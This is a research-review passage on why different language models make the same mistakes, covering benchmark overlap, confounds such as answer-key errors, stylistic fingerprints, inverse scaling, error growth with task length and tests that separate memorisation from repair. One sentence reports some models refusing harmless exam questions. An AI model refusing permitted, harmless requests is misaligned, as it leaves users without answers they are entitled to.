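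When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were related. With other factors held constant, a shared developer raised the rate of agreement by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm, and a shared base architecture raised it by 7.6 points on Hugging Face. On Helm, accuracy had a larger effect than a shared developer. Two models of average accuracy from different companies agreed on about 60% of the questions they both got wrong, but the expected rate was about 74% if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a different measure that also takes into account the probability a model gives to each option.

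One unusual pair on HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3, chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. Separately trained models seem unlikely to match so closely, so the two may have an undisclosed connection.

Shared mistakes limit the value of asking several models. When models got a question about Colombian law wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. Weak models also lower a vote's accuracy, so shared mistakes may not be the only reason the vote did worse than the best model.

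### How often two models share an error

How often two models are wrong together depends on their individual error rates as well as on how closely their errors are related. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two for true-or-false judgements. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false statements that each model accepts as true, then

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

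The first term is the overlap that unrelated errors would produce. The second is the extra overlap from the correlation ρ, which is 0 for unrelated errors.

Suppose two models each accept 10% of false statements. If their errors were unrelated, both would accept 1% of them. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) were 0.36, both would accept 4.2%, and reducing ρ to 0.26 would lower that to 3.3%. Cutting each model's error rate to 7% while ρ stayed at 0.36 would lower it further, to 2.8%.

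Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five lineages, using probes to read from each model's internal activity whether it classified a statement as true. Pairing models from different lineages rather than the same lineage lowered the correlation between the two models from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Someone who wants one model to check another may therefore benefit more from a more accurate checker than from one made by a different company.

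Similarity between models still matters when one grades another. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B grade other models' answers without an answer key. It accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B but 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the same questions in multiple-choice form (51% versus 41%).

### Could the tests create the agreement?

The chance level of 1/(k − 1) assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true. If 70% of wrong answers to a question go to one option, 20% to another and 10% to the third, two models that err independently in these proportions will choose the same wrong option 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of the time, rather than a third of the time. Agreement above the chance level therefore need not point to shared training, since a careless person might choose the same wrong option.

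Wrong answer keys can also make good models appear to share mistakes. Suppose the key is wrong for 2% of questions, and capable models all answer those questions correctly. These questions would make up about 4% of the recorded errors of a model that misses half the test, but 40% for a model that misses only 5%. More accurate models would then agree more often when marked wrong, even if their real mistakes had nothing in common.

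One precaution is to recheck common wrong answers. *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of Dutch word puzzles, rechecked every unreviewed wrong answer that had come up at least six times, then rescored all the models with a longer list of accepted answers.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines rough numerical estimates by 15 models. The errors of different models correlated at 0.59, compared with 0.91 for two answers from the same model. At a correlation of 0.59, averaging 30 estimates reduces error little more than averaging one and a half independent ones. Wrong answer keys do not seem to explain most of the overlap. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having a wrong key, but removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%.

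Gorbett and colleagues also found correlated errors on a set of statements with almost no labelling mistakes. The correlation for the models' answers was 0.28 on that set and 0.24 on the set with the most labelling mistakes. They also counted shared contradictions, which mistakes in the answer key cannot cause. A model that accepts both "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the opposite statement must be wrong about one of them. On direct opposites like these, 79 of 105 pairs of models clearly shared some contradictions. However, a general habit of answering yes could also produce shared contradictions.

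On multiple-choice tests, models can have a similar habit of preferring certain letters. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) shuffled the options of 48 graduate-level science questions. Two OpenAI models chose D only about 15% of the time, regardless of which answer was there. Two models that both avoid D will agree more often on the remaining letters.

Ding then compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of these questions, using a chance level that kept each model's letter preferences.

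| Model compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both missed | Same wrong option | Expected from letter preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 50% | 27% |

Letter preferences therefore explain part of the agreement but leave much of it unexplained, although the samples are tiny and the difference for Opus could be chance. Bad questions may explain some of the rest. All four models missed six questions, and on one of these they all answered D while the answer key listed B. Strong letter preferences may also be uncommon. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that the clearest letter preference in a group of 24 models came mostly from one very small model, Llama 3.2 1B.

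Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, controlled more directly for tempting wrong options. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often wrong answers to each question coincide, and counted only agreement beyond that level. They also compared the models' replies to unrelated open-ended prompts by measuring how much better a program compressed two replies together than separately. Pairs with more similarly structured replies shared more wrong answers on all ten tests, though the correlation was modest (about 0.22).

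Tempting wrong options and errors in the answer key should affect all pairs of equally capable models alike, so they cannot easily explain this link. Panels of five models chosen for their dissimilar replies gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable panels.

Overlap can be much smaller when questions are not multiple-choice. *Feedback Friction* (2025) compared the problems that three Llama models still got wrong after receiving feedback. Of the 14 competition maths problems that at least one model missed, all three missed five. In five-digit multiplication, all three missed only 0.7% of the problems that at least one missed. Models can therefore make the same kind of error, such as getting middle digits wrong, on different problems.

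### Elementary questions that many models miss

Most of these tests use specialised questions. *Humanity's First Exam* uses elementary ones, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, so it shows whether models share simpler mistakes too. It has 136 families of four questions, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill. People got the originals right 91% of the time, typically within about a minute.

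Kelly and colleagues gave every question six times to each of 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which produced 58,752 responses. Their strictest score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times in a row, for a total of 16 correct answers. If a model got a question right c times out of six, the chance that four tries drawn from those six are all correct is

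C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four tries from n. The family's score is the product of this fraction for its four questions. A model with 23 correct answers out of 24 scores 1 × 1 × 1 × 5/15, or 33%, for that family.

If a model has a 99% chance of being right on each try, and the tries are independent, it gets all 16 right only about 85% of the time (0.99¹⁶). The last column below shows the same calculation using each model's actual accuracy on a single try.

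| Model | One try | At least one of 16 | All 16 | All 16 if every try were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% | 23% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 98.5% | 25.6% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% | under 1% |

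The models did better than the figures in the last column because their errors were not spread evenly across questions. GPT-6.2 Astra answered a question correctly four times in a row 97.5% of the time, barely less than its 97.8% for one try, so it must have repeatedly failed the same few questions.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to solve these tasks and fail mainly because they use it inconsistently, but the evidence is mixed. Getting at least one of 16 tries right is weak evidence of ability, because one easy variant is enough. On average, about half of the shortfall in the strictest score came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, which looks more like inability than inconsistency.

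Different models also tended to fail the same questions. In families where at least three models failed, the hardest question accounted for 61% of the failures on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on a random member of the family. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Across all 18 models, that variant was answered wrong in 78 of 108 tries, and the other three questions in only 11 of 324. Something about the variant evidently makes it hard for models from all three companies. A manual check found it unambiguous, but the human scores cover only the original questions, so it is less certain that people would find this variant easy.

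An AI judge, Claude Fable 5.2, sorted the wrong answers by cause. Visual perception was involved in 73% of them, mainly through misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). A second AI judge, from Google, assigned the same cause 84% of the time. In 40% of the cases where a model failed a question, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element.

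In another 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked. For example, it gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle after the condition that makes that answer correct had been changed. These are default answers, like saying that a five-legged dog has four legs.

People struggle with different questions than the models do, so general difficulty cannot explain which ones the models miss. On the questions used before the final selection, people did worst on maths and symbol manipulation (76%) and best on pictures (84%). The models were right on 98% of the final maths questions but only 83% of the final picture questions. Because the two sets of questions differ, only the order of the categories is comparable.

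The question set includes only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong. This probably inflates the error rates and the overlap between developers, because it favours questions that are hard for many models over questions that only one gets wrong.

Sixteen of the 18 models tested came out after the questions were finished, so the filter did not directly target them. The filter also cannot easily explain why failures cluster on one question in a family, because all four questions had passed a similar filter. But the exam counts only whether models fail the same questions, not whether they give the same wrong answer, so its results are not directly comparable with measures of how often models agree when they are wrong.

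### Habits that differ between developers

On the same exam, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the questions they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The second judge found less hedging overall, but the same order (26%, 10% and 6%). Kelly and colleagues did not label correct answers for hedging, so they cannot tell whether it is a useful warning or just a manner of speaking.

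Only Anthropic's models refused any of these harmless questions. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time, and counting its non-answers as correct would raise its score for all 16 tries from 63.0% to 67.4%. Wrong answers can also differ between model families. When counting letters, small Qwen and Gemma models defaulted to "1", while Llama models gave a range of answers.

The clearest differences are in wording. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 responses from each of five chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) and trained a classifier on most of them. The classifier identified which chatbot wrote a new response 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

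To find out what gives the models away, they altered the texts and trained new classifiers on the results.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original responses | 97.1% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Only the formatting, such as headings and lists | 73.1% |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| A Chinese translation | 91.8% |
| A summary | 58.1% |

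Word choice alone is enough to identify the source of most responses. For example, GPT-4o favoured "certainly" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". But the classifier did nearly as well on paraphrases and translations, which replace much of that wording, so the models' responses must also differ in what they mention.

Models can have distinctive styles and still make the same mistakes. Two models can give the same wrong answer in different words, and a classifier can tell them apart by combining many small differences across a long response. A four-option question has only three wrong answers, so models that get it wrong have much less room to differ.

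### Why the errors overlap

Developers draw on many of the same sources, including Wikipedia, Stack Overflow and the web archive Common Crawl. Shared data is the most convincing explanation for default answers, because a network's design does not contain the textbook answer to a riddle. The data alone does not explain why a model answers the familiar version of a question when the one it was given differs.

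Some shared errors may come from the human writing that models are trained on. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. The models overestimated the probability of events more in some topics than in others, and human forecasts made before ChatGPT's release showed a similar pattern (a correlation of 0.87). This is consistent with the models having learned the bias from human writing, but the comparison covers only five topics.

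Spiro's main result, a correlation of 0.77 between the models' forecasting errors, is less informative than it looks because forecasting the same events can create much of the correlation by itself. An error here is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If two forecasters use unrelated methods but always give probabilities close to 50%, both have errors near −0.5 when the event happens and +0.5 when it doesn't, so their errors correlate almost perfectly.

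The effect of shared design is harder to isolate. The 7.6 points that Kim and colleagues attribute to a shared architecture may partly reflect shared data or starting weights, since many models on public leaderboards are modified versions of the same few originals. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), generative models sorting political texts into categories tended to misclassify the same documents, while RoBERTa, an older network for analysing text, made mistakes on different ones. But RoBERTa also relied more on labelled examples of the task, so the difference in errors may not be due to its architecture.

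The training objective could also be a common cause. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that fitting a model to the distribution of language causes errors by itself, and that flaws in the architecture can add more. If so, every developer's models should make some errors, but it does not follow from this alone that they will give the same wrong answer.

Training on another model's output is the only cause here that researchers have tested by intervention, and they measured its effect on style rather than on mistakes. In one setup, a classifier could tell apart responses from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B 96.5% of the time before either model had any chat training. After Sun and colleagues trained both on the same ChatGPT-generated conversations, accuracy fell to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. They also trained one copy of a Qwen model on Llama's responses and another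 on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. These results show that the style came from the training text rather than the network.

This may already have happened between commercial models. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of their classifier's training, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's responses to ChatGPT. That could mean xAI trained Grok on ChatGPT's output, directly or through web pages that contain it. But the classifier had to choose one of the models it was trained on, and ChatGPT may have had the most ordinary style.

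A model trained on another model's answers could copy its mistakes as well as its style, because some of those answers are wrong. The same experiment could test this. If training Llama and Gemma on ChatGPT's conversations made their wrong answers match more often, and training them on an equal amount of human writing did not, that would show that copied output is one cause of shared errors. Training identical networks on separate collections of text, and different networks on the same collection, would show how much of the remaining overlap in errors comes from data and how much from design.

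## Do these errors disappear as models grow or reason for longer?

Newer models make most of these errors less often, but the reason is harder to identify because a new model usually differs from its predecessor in size, training text, reasoning and access to tools at once. If greater size reduced an error, the error should become rarer still in larger models, but an error that a developer fixed by training on a famous example may return when someone changes the example.

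### Five meanings of "scale"

People who expect scale to fix an error can mean five different things, and each needs its own experiment.

| What increases | How to test it alone |
|---|---|
| Parameters | Train networks of several sizes on the same text |
| Training data | Train the same network on more text |
| Reasoning tokens | Let the same model write more or less before it answers |
| Outside tools | Let the same model run code or enlarge an image |
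| Training on the known error | Train the same model on examples of the error, then test it on different ones |

Increasing model size, changing the training and allowing longer reasoning do not all help with the same errors. Small networks trained only on answers did no better at four-digit multiplication with 12 layers than with two. Tuning SDXL on anatomy and picking the best of ten images gave it a lower rate of severe errors than a model 4.6 times as large. In *Humanity's First Exam*, extra reasoning helped much more with text than with pictures.

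A correct answer to a famous question could come from any of the five. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* presents screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers trained recent models on the "strawberry" question. Screenshots are weak evidence about training data, and models could also have learned the answer from the many web pages that discuss it. Either way, a model that answers this question correctly may still miscount letters in other words.

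Changing only the prompt can also raise a model's score. In February 2026, people began asking chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 or 100 metres away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but most models said to walk. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on this question with six prompts, running each one 20 times. The model was never right when given only the question. It was right 85% of the time when the prompt told it to set out the situation, task, action and result, and every time when the prompt also gave it a role and details about the user and the car.

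### When larger models did worse

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest that offered prizes for tasks on which larger language models do worse. It received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11. The tasks were easy for people, who agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time. "Larger" meant trained with more computation, so the contest did not separate the effect of more parameters from the effect of more data.

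Several winning tasks had prompts that called for something other than the default answer. In one, the model had to repeat a sentence containing the typo "prios". Small models usually copied it, while larger ones more often corrected it to "priors". Another task redefined π as 462 and asked a question that depended on the new value. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned common text more thoroughly and therefore rely less on the prompt. They attribute the other results to models imitating faulty human reasoning, solving an easier problem than the one in the prompt, or following misleading examples.

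Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM models on the 11 tasks. The largest PaLM model was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. As model size increased, accuracy fell and then rose on six tasks, kept falling on four, and rose throughout on one.

Wei and colleagues' explanation is that many of these tasks contain a tempting easier task. Small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models can do only the easier one, which leads them to the wrong answer more often than guessing would. The largest models can ignore the easier task. Wei and colleagues did not test this directly, but a single solved example in the prompt, which makes the intended task clearer, flattened or reversed the decline on the remaining four tasks. Rising accuracy also does not mean that a task is solved, since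 on several tasks the largest model was still no better than the smallest.

These models are now several generations old, and the contest selected tasks because larger models failed them. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) gives a better idea of how common such reversals are by comparing smaller and larger vision-language models from the same lineage on many kinds of question. The larger model did clearly worse in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. The share was 14% on BLINK, a visual perception test, and only 1% on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. Some comparisons used as few as 20 questions, so chance may account for some of these reversals.

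On the BLINK benchmark, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters scored 62.4%, while one with 4 billion scored 66.4%. The first model is larger in total parameters, but it uses only about 3 billion of them for any one token, so it does not do more computation per token than the second.

Larger gaps in favour of small models usually come from selected questions. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), small models averaged 66.1% and large ones 41.5% on problems selected because size seemed to hurt performance. Selecting problems this way exaggerates the difference, because small models will have done better on some of them by luck. The title suggests that large models may do worse because they write too much.

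### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Writing out steps helps models count items, decode ciphers and multiply. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks with distractions to look for cases where it does harm. In the simplest task, the prompt mentions two items, such as an apple and an orange, and adds one to five irrelevant pieces of Python code or statements about probabilities. It then asks how many fruits there are, and the correct answer is always two.

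They varied the amount of reasoning in two ways. First, they asked the model for more or less reasoning. Second, they let it reason freely, collected five responses to each question and sorted them by length. The third row below covers logic puzzles in which the model must work out, for example, who lives in which house.

| Task | Asked to reason for longer | Longer of its own responses |
|---|---|---|
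| Counting, irrelevant maths | Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to 85–90%; OpenAI's o3 was stable | Opus 4 fell similarly; DeepSeek R1 fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors |
| Counting, irrelevant code | Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to about 80%; o3 improved | Opus 4 fell less; R1 was stable |
| Logic puzzles | Mixed results | All three fell |

The middle column is better evidence that longer reasoning causes errors, because the researchers controlled the amount of reasoning. In the last column, a response may be long because the model was already having difficulty with the problem. That may explain much of R1's drop from 70% to 30%, the largest in the table, since the drop did not occur when the researchers asked for longer reasoning.

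In its written reasoning, Opus 4 often considered the simple answer, then returned to the irrelevant details and tried to use them all, which may explain its errors. In another task, it had to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 to the real grades. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress. Showing it examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this.

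Familiar wording caused a different error. One question gave a 50.7% chance that two people in a room shared a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models treated it as the birthday paradox and attempted a complicated calculation instead of answering "one". o3 did better when Gema and colleagues added more distractions, presumably because these made the question resemble the paradox less.

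Longer reasoning did little harm on ordinary arithmetic tests or on the tasks from the earlier contest. The errors that appeared as models grew therefore seem to be largely different from those that appeared with longer reasoning.

*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) separates reasoning that is merely wasteful from reasoning that turns a right answer into a wrong one. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that such changes became a problem after about 2,000 tokens on easy questions and 8,000 on hard ones. If this holds more widely, the best amount of reasoning depends on the question, and a fixed high setting will lead to worse answers on some easy questions.

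### Errors that grow with the length of a task

Some tasks, such as reversing a list or adding long numbers, consist of one easy step repeated many times. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) proposes a formula for how accuracy falls as these tasks get longer.

They assume that the model follows a correct method but that its attention is slightly inaccurate, so irrelevant tokens add small errors to the vector from which it chooses the next token. The largest error during the task has q independent parts, each with an average of zero and a variance of σ²c², where c is the length of the task. The model writes a wrong token if the squared length of the error exceeds a threshold τ². The chance of a completely correct answer is then

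a = γ(q/2, q / (2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

r = qσ² / τ²

Γ is the gamma function and γ is the incomplete gamma function. Their ratio is the probability that the error stays below the threshold. The product rc² is the average squared error as a multiple of the threshold, and q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one.

For example, the researchers asked models to multiply 7,869 by a number with c digits, showing their working but not running code. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best fit was r = 0.022 and q = 2.5. With five digits, rc² is 0.022 × 25 = 0.55, so the average squared error is about half the threshold, and the formula gives an accuracy of 85%. With ten digits, rc² is 2.2, and the formula gives 32%.

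The table gives the formula's values for Flash, for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro (r = 0.0079, q = 4.8) and for Flash with a different prompt (r = 0.00382, q = 4.6).

| Digits | Flash | Pro | Flash, digits labelled by place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 32% | 72% | 97% |
| 15 | 14% | 28% | 68% |
| 20 | 7% | 10% | 35% |

According to the formula, the stronger model still makes the error, but on longer inputs. Accuracy falls to 50% at about 8 digits for Flash and 12 for Pro. For reversing lists, it falls to 50% at about 67 and 170 items, respectively. If q stays the same, reducing r to a quarter of its value doubles the length a model can handle at any given accuracy, and only r = 0 would remove the limit. Google has not published the sizes of these models, so the comparison shows the effect of a better model but cannot isolate the effect of more parameters.

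The formula also shows why a perfect score on short problems is weak evidence that an error is gone. Pro would get nearly every five-digit problem right and still fail most 15-digit ones. The 2026 models that multiplied nine-digit numbers without a mistake could have a similar limit with longer numbers.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks and three models with about 200,000 prompts. It fitted well in nearly every case, and much better than the simpler assumption that each token has a separate chance of error. In several tasks, the prompt spelled out the method, so the models' errors there did not come from failing to find one.

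The formula failed completely only for Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with the length of the numbers. When the prompt made Pro add digit by digit in a fixed way, the formula fitted again. Pro may therefore switch methods for numbers of different lengths, which would break the formula's assumption that it always uses one method.

The good fit supports the curve more strongly than it supports the explanation. Each curve has two adjustable numbers, and many formulas can describe a smooth decline from 100% towards zero. A variance proportional to c fitted the data as well as one proportional to c², and the researchers chose c² because it gave values of q that were easier to interpret. They also did not look for the errors inside the models' attention.

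The different prompt in the last column was meant to test the explanation by having Flash label each digit with its place value, so that attention could find the right digits more easily. Flash with this prompt beat Pro with the usual one. But the new prompt also had Flash add one column of digits at a time, and the smaller steps alone could have helped.

A model can avoid this limit by running code, but the limit still applies when the model copies long numbers into or out of the program, because copying is also a repetitive task.

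### Telling repair from memorisation

To test whether a model has stopped making an error or has only memorised a famous answer, researchers change the question so that the memorised answer no longer helps but the required skill stays the same. They can ask a model to count the letters in newly invented words, or change a condition in a riddle so that the well-known answer is wrong. They can ask an image generator for 13 marbles scattered on a floor instead of 13 eggs, or for a clock showing 6:50.

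*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) builds such a test from 25 classic puzzles, changing numbers or conditions in each so that the same kind of reasoning leads to a different answer. It also turns 43 of the open-ended variants into multiple-choice questions to check whether a model that fails can still pick out the right answer.

*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares genuine riddles with questions that sound like riddles but have a plain, literal answer. Nine models averaged 84.9% on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the literal questions. The models that could complete more of the genuine riddles nearly word for word also solved more of them (a correlation of 0.88), which suggests they had memorized the answers. But with only nine models, the correlation could also arise because better models both memorize more and reason better.

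In a stronger test, *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) alters famous puzzles until the answer is trivial. Even reasoning models gave the original puzzle's solution about a fifth of the time. Every model did better when the same trivial questions had a different setting and wording. The logic had not changed, so the familiar wording must have caused many of the errors.

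Varying a question can also reveal unreliable skill when the question has no famous answer. *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* tests models on how many sisters Alice's brother has, given the numbers of her brothers and sisters. Changing the numbers doesn't change the difficulty. Reasoning models did clearly better than ordinary ones, but their accuracy still varied a great deal between versions.

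A lower score on altered questions can also come from flaws in the alterations. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) added one seemingly relevant but unnecessary clause to school maths problems, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. Many people used the result to argue that language models don't reason. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test with new clauses, because the originals were not public, and initially found a similar drop. An AI model then checked whether each clause was irrelevant, and only 117 of 945 passed. In one that failed, some of a player's three-point baskets had later counted as two-pointers, which a sensible reader might well factor into the total.

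On the remaining questions, accuracy fell by no more than about two percentage points, and none of the drops was statistically significant. This was true even of GPT-4o, whose accuracy had fallen from 94.9% to 63.0% in the original test. So the improvement came mainly from better questions, not from a newer model. With only 117 questions, the retest may have been too small to detect a drop of a few points, and a second AI checker's results differed for many of the clauses.

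### The car wash question, tested in pairs

The most thorough check of this kind is Opper AI's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, which found only five that answered the car wash question correctly every time. People don't always get it right either. Of 10,000 respondents, 71.5% correctly chose to drive.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 new questions in which numbers distract from an impossible plan, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, objected to the plan 54.8% of the time. Models often failed even though they could state the relevant knowledge when asked without the distracting task. The researchers kept only questions that had made a strong model fail, so the scores are not everyday error rates. Because every plan was impossible, a model that tended to suspect tricks would have scored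 well.

A model may answer "drive" because the car has to be at the car wash, or because it has learned that driving is the safe answer to such questions. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between these explanations by asking about a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card, for which walking is the better choice.

They wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions that differ in about a word. In one version a hidden requirement applies, and in the other it does not. If p₁ is how often the model acts on the requirement when it applies, and p₂ how often it does so when it doesn't, the score is

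S = p₁ − p₂

A model that always outputs "drive" gets full marks on the usual test but scores zero here. The table shows five of the ten models, with S calculated before rounding.

| | Requirement applies (p₁) | Does not apply (p₂) | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
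| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| People | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 answered every question of the usual kind correctly but ranked fourth of the ten on pairs, because it often acted on requirements that weren't there. The human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only pairs on which people mostly agreed.

The original error had not gone away either. On questions like the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination, the ten models acted on that requirement 73% of the time, compared with 92–100% on other kinds of questions. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, they chose to drive only 46% of the time on average.

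In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues asked seven open models about distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly each preferred walking to driving. For a car wash, the preference for walking should have been low at every distance, because the car has to be there. Instead, it fell with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, though from a lower starting point. Six models preferred walking to a nearby car wash, and among the Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, size did not steadily reduce the error. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly preferred driving, but mainly because it had little preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

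The paired questions also cast doubt on remedies that change only the prompt. Li and colleagues tested three such changes on four models, including telling the model to list the necessary conditions or break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model clearly improved S, by 0.04. They did not test the prompt that raised Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0% to 85%, which Jo tested only on a question where driving is right. Asking the same model about the gift card with that prompt would show whether the prompt made it take the car into account or just made it more likely to say "drive".
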